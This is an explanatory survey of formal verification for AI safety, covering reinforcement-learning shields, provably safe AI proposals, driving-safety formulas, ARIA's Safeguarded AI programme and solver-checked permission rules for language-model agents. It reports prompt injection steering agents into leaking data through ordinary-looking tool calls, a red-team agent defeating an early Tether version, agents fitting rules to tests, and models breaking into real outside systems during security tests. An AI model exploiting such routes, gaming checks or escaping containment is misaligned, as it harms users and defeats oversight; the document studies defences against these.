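A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished network that was trained without a shield, whereas a pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts restrictions on its actions. However, replacing actions can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. If the agent ranks its options, the shield can replace an unsafe choice with the highest-ranked safe one.

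Shields often speed up learning, because the agent wastes less time on disasters. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal while an adversary tried to catch them. They computed the shield assuming the adversary would make the best possible moves. Across five training runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agents never learned to avoid the adversary and it kept catching them. In another task, agents crossed ground beside lava with a 10% chance of slipping. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. Shielded agents with a risk limit of 1% or 0.1% fell in only a few times.

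Both environments are small grids, and Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the models for them automatically. For other environments, someone still has to write the model, which the two researchers describe as a formidable challenge.

An agent may come to depend on its shield. Under a post-shield, it may learn to propose an unsafe action because the shield always replaces it with a good one. Programmers can punish such proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make them. An agent trained with a pre-shield never tries the forbidden actions, so it doesn't learn why they are bad. Koenighofer and colleagues also note that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

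The usual solution is to leave the shield in place after training, because the safety guarantee covers the agent and shield together. This works as long as the shield functions and its model stays accurate. If a car's brakes wear out, for example, the shield may allow actions that are no longer safe, and the agent may have had little practice in avoiding them. Engineers can measure how much the agent depends on the shield by running the trained agent in a simulator with the shield switched off.

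## From 2023: whether proofs can cover the open world

A shield for a warehouse cart works because someone has listed everything that moves in the warehouse, but nobody can write such a list for a public street. A ladder may fall off a lorry, a child may run out after a ball, and other drivers react to what the car does. An environment is *open* if it can contain objects, people or other agents that the model leaves out. Requirements can also be open. "The tank never overflows" is easy to write as a formula, but there is no agreed formula for "cause no harm".

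People often sum this up by saying that the world is too complex to verify. That merges three separate obstacles, which are easier to tell apart if we imagine an infinitely fast computer:

- *Too many states.* The computer would remove this obstacle from any finite model. Real computers help much less, because a hundredfold increase in speed only pays for one more cart on the warehouse floor.
- *An inaccurate model.* If the model contains no ladders, the computer will prove that the car never hits one. More computing power allows more detailed models, fitted to more data, but someone still has to observe the world and notice what is missing.
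- *A missing specification.* The computer has nothing to check until someone decides what counts as harm.

### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore use the work of a system they don't trust if they required a proof with every program or action it proposed.

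Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends this to machines. Computer chips would run a program only if it came with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also need a proof to operate. A terrorist who designed a virus with AI would have to get past all these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs not to be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover how to do a task and then rewrite the method as ordinary code with a proof.

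A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises hold, so "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. These attacks didn't contradict the proofs, because the models left those properties out.

Dalrymple's 16 co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, and their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The group grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

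| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: a probabilistic model of causes and effects, fully checked by human experts | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
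| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For a strong guarantee, they want a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least report how much of the state space it has not yet covered. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for each, instead of predicting what a person will do.

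Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard the specification is to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the specification needs a detailed world model too. Engineers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

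### A formula for following distance

Driving is a good test of these ideas because the environment is open but the main danger is easy to define. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their specification, based on the duty of care in tort law, is that the car never causes an accident. They didn't require that it never be in one, because a car on a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

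They formalise five common-sense rules, about not hitting cars from behind, not cutting in recklessly, not insisting on right of way, taking care where visibility is poor, and avoiding any accident the car can avoid without causing another. The rule about hitting cars from behind requires a gap of at least

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate by up to *a* during that time, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

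Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 m before it stops and the front car travels 25 m, so the gap must be at least 40.4 m. If the gap shrinks below that, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

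Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X for motion along the lane. As with a shield, the proof doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the rules are more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive.

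The rules also avoid the state explosion. For each other vehicle, the car works out the highest acceleration it may use, then it takes the lowest of these limits. Ten vehicles need ten small calculations instead of one analysis of all their joint positions. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

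The guarantee rests on several assumptions about other drivers:

- The driver in front brakes no harder than *B*.
- The driver in front does not reverse.
- A driver coming the other way in the same lane also brakes, within a set response time and with at least a set force.
- For there to be no accidents at all, everyone on the road has to follow the rules.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 m, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. Raising *B* makes such cases rarer but requires longer gaps. With no limit on *B*, the rear car would have to stay 65.4 m behind, as if every car in front were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, which seems sensible because the choice depends partly on how much risk and delay people will accept.

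### Testing by the mile

The alternative to proof is to drive and count accidents. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So about 3/*p* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches that rate takes 3 million hours of driving without a fatal accident, or 90 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Their own figure is 30 million miles, but a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident. They think the public will demand a rate a thousand times lower, which would take 90 billion miles to demonstrate. A change to the software could introduce a new fault,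 so the test miles would have to be driven again.

The largest published record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026, Waymo reported on more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. Waymo gives these rates per million miles, with human rates adjusted to the areas where its cars drive:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers |
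|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, and it didn't require a proof. The data come from surface streets in five areas with little snow and combine many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped.

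Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, and it publishes no separate comparison for them. The human rate on the roads where it drives may be well below the 2017 estimate. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the 3/*p* rule would require 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Demonstrating the thousandfold improvement would require 90 billion miles, of which Waymo has driven 0.3%.

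Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hope to reach that target with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Their proof covers the car's decisions, so only the sensors are left to test, and the car has at least two separate sensor systems. If each missed a danger once in 30,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. Confirming the rate for one system takes around 90,000 hours by the 3/*p* rule. But independence is a strong assumption, because heavy fog could blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

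### How far the replies to critics go

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to check for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

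Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but the guarantee is only as good as the evidence for ε. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the model is wrong once in a million decisions, the guarantee for one hour is 96.5%. Reducing the risk to one in a billion per hour requires an ε below 3 in 100 trillion. Confirming that by observation alone takes 3 billion hours, the same as testing the car itself. Conformal prediction would need a similar amount of data.

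A model still has an advantage over test mileage alone, because engineers can check some of its assumptions without the driverless car. They can measure how hard people brake in ordinary cars, and the results stay useful when the driverless car's software changes. But people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. A run-time monitor can check for such changes in behavior, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend pairing one with a fallback controller.

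#### Harmful DNA

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proofs would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

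One reader called Dickson's argument a straw man because the proposal was for synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The objection is partly right, since Dalrymple and colleagues list such machines among the easier tasks, but another of their examples is an AI system that bounds the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence. A machine that compares each order with a list of banned sequences needs no model of the human body, and a proof about it looks feasible. This restriction makes the proof possible by leaving out the question of which sequences are dangerous, so the machine would still produce any dangerous sequence missing from the list.

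Omohundro answered Dickson in the discussion of the essay, partly by arguing that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Even if they do, the theory doesn't provide a usable model. Nobody can compute the behaviour of a body from its particles, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Someone has to measure those facts. Dickson mentions a project that produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping just one millionth of a human brain.

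#### Bugs in other people's servers

Omohundro's better reply is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This has worked well for software, including seL4 and the aircraft programs checked with Astrée. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that this approach protects only the program itself. To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, engineers would need a description of every way other systems can break, since every message the program sends may look harmless. That specification is missing, even though everything involved is software.

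Omohundro's answer was to protect the server instead. Its owner can specify what the server must withstand, such as any attempt to extract its keys, without knowing who will attack it. This replaces an impossible specification with a manageable one for each verified system. The approach doesn't protect people, forests or old servers, and an AI system could also act outside the verified infrastructure.

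#### AI that writes the models and the proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work. They were right about proofs, as the software proofs of 2026 show. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Neural network verifiers face the same limit but still settle many useful cases.

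Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with models before superintelligence. Experts had already spent millions of hours on the modelling problems, so Dickson saw little reason to expect a breakthrough from expert-level AI. This underrates how much faster and more cheaply AI can work. The stronger reason for doubt is that models need measurements, which faster thinking doesn't replace. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models they can also analyse formally, with a measurable error. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a learned model safe, because errors elsewhere, such as in memory or planning, can still lead to unsafe decisions.

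AI can also suggest specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree. People then have to decide which one they meant.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way.

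Finally, Dickson asked how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that a proof describes their actual machine, or how the user of a chatbot could know which program is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks proofs itself, but people would still have to inspect how that hardware was built.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The plan published in 2024 was to use advanced AI in areas such as energy and supply chains, with a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only if its output comes with a mathematical guarantee. The programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only this way.

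In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised systems to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

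Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the programme's new aims in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The tools should let many AI agents build models and proofs together in a shared store that can reject any theorem without a valid proof. Other tools will help people examine the specifications and assumptions, because people still have to trust these. Ammann lists Dickson's question about matching a proof to the right system among the unsolved problems.

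The programme's researchers are still building and testing the toolkit, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that the work is due to end in late 2027. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA has also given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose subjects range from code on Android phones to ways of containing AI agents.

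ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, but cybersecurity also suits the method. A program's code already describes much of its behaviour precisely, and "nobody gets in without valid credentials" is easier to formalise than "cause no harm". An earlier American programme also provided good evidence that the method works. Its formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

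## From 2025: rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions, such as opening a file, sending an email or running a command, and reading the results. Nobody can list every situation such an agent may face, because an email can contain almost any text, and the environment also includes websites that change daily and software that belongs to other people.

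But the agent can affect this environment only through *tool calls*, short requests that name an action, a target and sometimes a few details. Researchers therefore turned to proving properties of the permission rules that a checkpoint uses to allow or refuse each call. Like the proof for a shield, such a proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Most permission rules are simpler than a shield because they don't model what happens after the call.

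NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, runs agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer. NVIDIA explains that a supervisor checks outgoing requests. It can let an agent read from an online service while blocking changes to it, and it keeps the real passwords out of the sandbox.

### Comparing two rule sets with a solver

Permission rules are easy to get wrong. The security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a rule about a single account that turned out to give access to everybody *except* that account. AWS has a tool called Zelkova that translates rules into formulas. This one became

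(resource = test-bucket) ∧ (account ≠ 11112222333),

which is true exactly when the rule allows a request. Once rules are formulas, a satisfiability solver can compare them.

Suppose an agent may read files in one folder and send data to one host:

Old: (action = read ∧ path begins with "/project/") ∨ (action = send ∧ host = reports.example)

Someone then rewrites the rules and leaves out a slash:

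New: (action = read ∧ path begins with "/project") ∨ (action = send ∧ host = reports.example)

To find out whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones refused, a program asks the solver for a request that satisfies New ∧ ¬Old. There are two cases:

1. If the action is "send", the host would have to be reports.example and also not be reports.example, which is impossible.
2. If the action is "read", the path must begin with "/project" but not with "/project/". The solver can return "/project-private/salaries.csv".

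The missing slash allows access to a second folder, and the solver returns a concrete request that shows the mistake. If the developer had narrowed the rule to "/project/docs/" instead, a newly allowed path would have to begin with "/project/docs/" but not with "/project/". No such path exists, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable", which proves that the new rules allow nothing the old ones refused. This result covers all of the more than 10⁹⁸⁰⁰ possible paths of up to 4,095 bytes without listing any.

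Zelkova uses *SMT solvers*, which extend satisfiability solvers to text, numbers and other data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, reports that Zelkova is sound. The problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, like model checking for systems described by formulas, but the rules people write seem much easier to check than the worst case. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* reports that a related AWS tool, which summarises who has access to what, took less than a second per finding on a large set of real rules.

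Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how NVIDIA brought this method from cloud permissions to agents. NVIDIA did so because people can't review permission changes as fast as many long-running agents need them. When NVIDIA's OpenShell blocks a request, the agent can propose a narrow change to the rules, which a developer approves or rejects from outside the sandbox (NVIDIA, *Use Policy Advisor*). OpenShell's solver-based checker can show that a set of rules stays within a given boundary, or find an action the rules allow outside it, so the developer doesn't have to work this out by reading the rules.

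In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (November 2026), Raman announced that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open permission language, partly because comparing two Cedar rule sets is decidable. AWS offers a similar analysis for Cedar, which can check, for example, whether anyone but the owner could ever view a file.

Agents now write permission rules and also request changes to them. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may fit its rules to the existing tests and then fail on inputs no test covers. Google has released a framework that uses the solver Z3 to prove such rules correct.

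These proofs compare a new rule set with an old one, so if the old one was too permissive, the new one can pass and still be dangerous. In the example, both rule sets let the agent send anything to reports.example, including what it has just read.

### Rules that depend on history

Reading a private file and sending a message may each be harmless, but a message sent after reading the file could leak its contents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of tool calls that each look ordinary. A rule such as "after reading private data, send nothing outside" would stop an agent from reading the file and then leaking it in a message. A run-time monitor can enforce this rule with a table of three states, like the one for downloaded programs in 2000.

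Such a rule needs a detailed record of what happened. If the record shows that the agent sent a message but not where the text came from, the monitor can't distinguish a leak from an ordinary reply. The same study found that the quality of the record matters as much as what the rule language can express. Rules that are too general also interfere with normal work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites the study's result that its generic rules reacted to 29.3% of harmless runs.

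An agent's full history is too varied to check exhaustively, so *ActGov* (2026) reduces it to a finite set of records, such as whether the rules permit a certain tool. The agent and its checkpoint then form a finite state machine. With twelve yes-or-no records, it would have at most 4,096 states, few enough for the model checkers of the 1980s. The state machine leaves out the language model and the internet, and the proof covers only what the records describe.

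History can also involve several agents, for example when one reads a private file and passes a summary to another that sends messages. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system whose rules can track data through any number of such steps.

### Tether: labels that travel with the data

A ban on all messages after one private read is safe but very restrictive. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, for agents that type commands into a terminal. Tether labels each file and internet host as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. It also keeps a label for everything the agent has seen so far and records whether the agent has administrator rights. A separate scale marks data as trusted or untrusted.

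The labels change as the agent acts. These are simplified versions of some of the rules for updating them:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read file *f* | the agent's label becomes the higher of its own and *f*'s |
| Write to file *f* | *f*'s label becomes the higher of its own and the agent's |
| Copy *f* to *g* | *g* takes *f*'s label |
| Upload *f* to a host | no change |

One permission rule allows an upload only if the agent and the file are both labeled Public, or if the host is on an approved list.

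Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy made the report Sensitive. The agent has not seen the inventory, so its own label remains Public and it can still upload other public files. If it had displayed the inventory, its label would have risen to Sensitive and Tether would block every upload to an unapproved host.

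Tether can't tell from the text of a command what the command will do, so it tries the command out:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, where changes don't affect the real files.
2. It records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and holds back any message to the internet.
3. It translates the record into a sequence of actions like those in the table, of which there are eleven kinds.
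4. It checks these actions against the rules. If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards them.

#### What Lean checks

The proof assistant Lean checks the part of Tether that applies the rules. Some theorems hold for every rule set. For example, adding a permission can never override another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

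Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the 24 rules they used in their tests. One is that if the agent has seen nothing Secret at the start, it never will. The proof is by induction, as in IC3. The agent's label can rise only when it reads a file or receives data from a host, and the rules block both if the source is Secret. No single action can raise the agent's label to Secret, so no sequence of actions can either. Copying a Secret file doesn't get around the rules, because the copy keeps the label. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

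#### What rests on testing

The translation in stage 3 has no proof. If it misses an action, a file may keep a label that is too low, and the theorems would then apply to a sequence of events that didn't happen. Tether therefore over-approximates data flow. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as data moving from the first to the second, even if the program wrote something unrelated.

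To look for gaps, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations and compared Tether's translation with the correct one. They also had a second agent try to defeat the system on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after they had fixed the gaps it exposed. These tests make the translation more trustworthy but can't rule out remaining gaps. The guarantee also relies on the operating system, the tool that records system calls and the compiler.

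### Violations stopped and work lost

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) took a simpler approach without proofs. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. For instance, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the language model reconsider. The conditions can refer to earlier steps, but AgentSpec does not use labels to track data from file to file.

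Wang and his colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and wrote programs for 422 of them. The 58 programs in two categories did not contain the intended fault, and the rules flagged none of them. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two collections of software tasks. For comparison, they used Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They tried it with its standard instructions and with Tether's rules added:

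| System | Harmful cases | Stopped or flagged | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, coding | 364 programs | 91% | 17% of flagged programs were harmless |
| AgentSpec, household robot | 250 tasks | all | completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| AgentSpec, self-driving car | 8 scenarios | all | not reported |
| Tether | 344 runs | all | blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs |
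| Auto Mode, standard | the same 344 runs | 91.6% | blocked 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's rules | the same 344 runs | 89.2% | blocked 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether, because the 344 attacks include only those in which it can trace every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules using runs from these collections, so the results may be worse on new tasks. Tether missed none of the 344 attacks, so by the 3/*p* rule its miss rate is below 0.9% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks of the same kind. Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, which can't happen with fixed rules and labels.

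Most of Tether's 74 false alarms came from edits to protected system files that the task had not asked for, and a user might well want to know about those. Another 17 came from commands that searched many files, including secret ones. The agent may have seen nothing secret, but the system calls don't show whether it did.

A false-alarm rate of 4.7% may still be too high for everyday use. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, users would see about 470 false alarms for each attack and might get into the habit of approving everything.

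AgentSpec reacts only once its conditions are met. Its three developers later worked on ProbGuard, a monitor that uses a probabilistic model to predict violations so that it can intervene earlier. Suppose a robot picked up a full mug near a laptop in 100 recorded runs and spilled water on the laptop in 30 of them. Such a monitor would estimate a 30% risk of a spill and, with a risk limit of 20%, stop the robot when it picked up the mug. In those 100 runs, this would have prevented all 30 spills but also interrupted the 70 runs that ended without one. The estimate is useful only if new runs resemble the recorded ones.

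Checking a rule usually takes very little time. AgentSpec needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. *NOMOS* (2026) describes checks that take microseconds. Tether is slower because it has to trace every command, which Sistla and colleagues say noticeably slowed their experiments. They expect a faster tracing tool to help.

Refusing a tool call doesn't always stop an agent from finishing its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple checks can raise the share of tasks an agent completes by preventing mistakes that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible. *Soteria* (2026) combines its checks with a verified plan, which gives the agent a safe way to continue after a refusal, much as a fallback controller would.

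Writing good rules may be the larger burden. Wang and his colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and examples. The rules it wrote caught 87% of the risky code but prevented only five of the eight traffic violations. One rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, including onto a houseplant. NOMOS automatically translates a company's written rules into checks and looks for defects before the checks take effect, because a checkpoint would enforce a mistake exactly as written.

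### Permitted harm and false assumptions

An agent can cause harm using only permitted steps. Suppose it may postpone any delivery by a day. One postponement is harmless, but if the agent postpones every delivery to the same hospital, the hospital may run out of supplies. A rule could count postponements per customer, but only if someone anticipates the problem and the record includes the customer. The checkpoint also can't make the agent deliver anything, since, like any monitor of its kind, it can only refuse actions.

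In other cases the harm lies in what a text or program means. An agent with permission to edit a report can put false figures in it, and the system calls look the same as those for an honest edit. Sistla and colleagues judged that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a person or a language model to inspect the content. They suggest having a trusted language model classify such actions before the rules apply. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right, and people would still have to specify what counts as misleading.

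Tether also can't yet track data through databases or background programs. It can block an agent from using them, which is safe but rules out many ordinary software tasks.

The rules may also be based on a false belief about the agent's environment. A rule that lets an agent attack any machine in a test environment is reasonable only if that environment is sealed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated environments to the internet. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that developers responded to that summer's incidents by tightening containment, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what agents can do.

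A permission rule can reduce reliance on such beliefs. A rule that blocks connections to any host not on a short list works whether or not the environment is connected to the internet. But this too depends on every connection passing through the checkpoint, which engineers have to establish by inspecting and testing the actual system.
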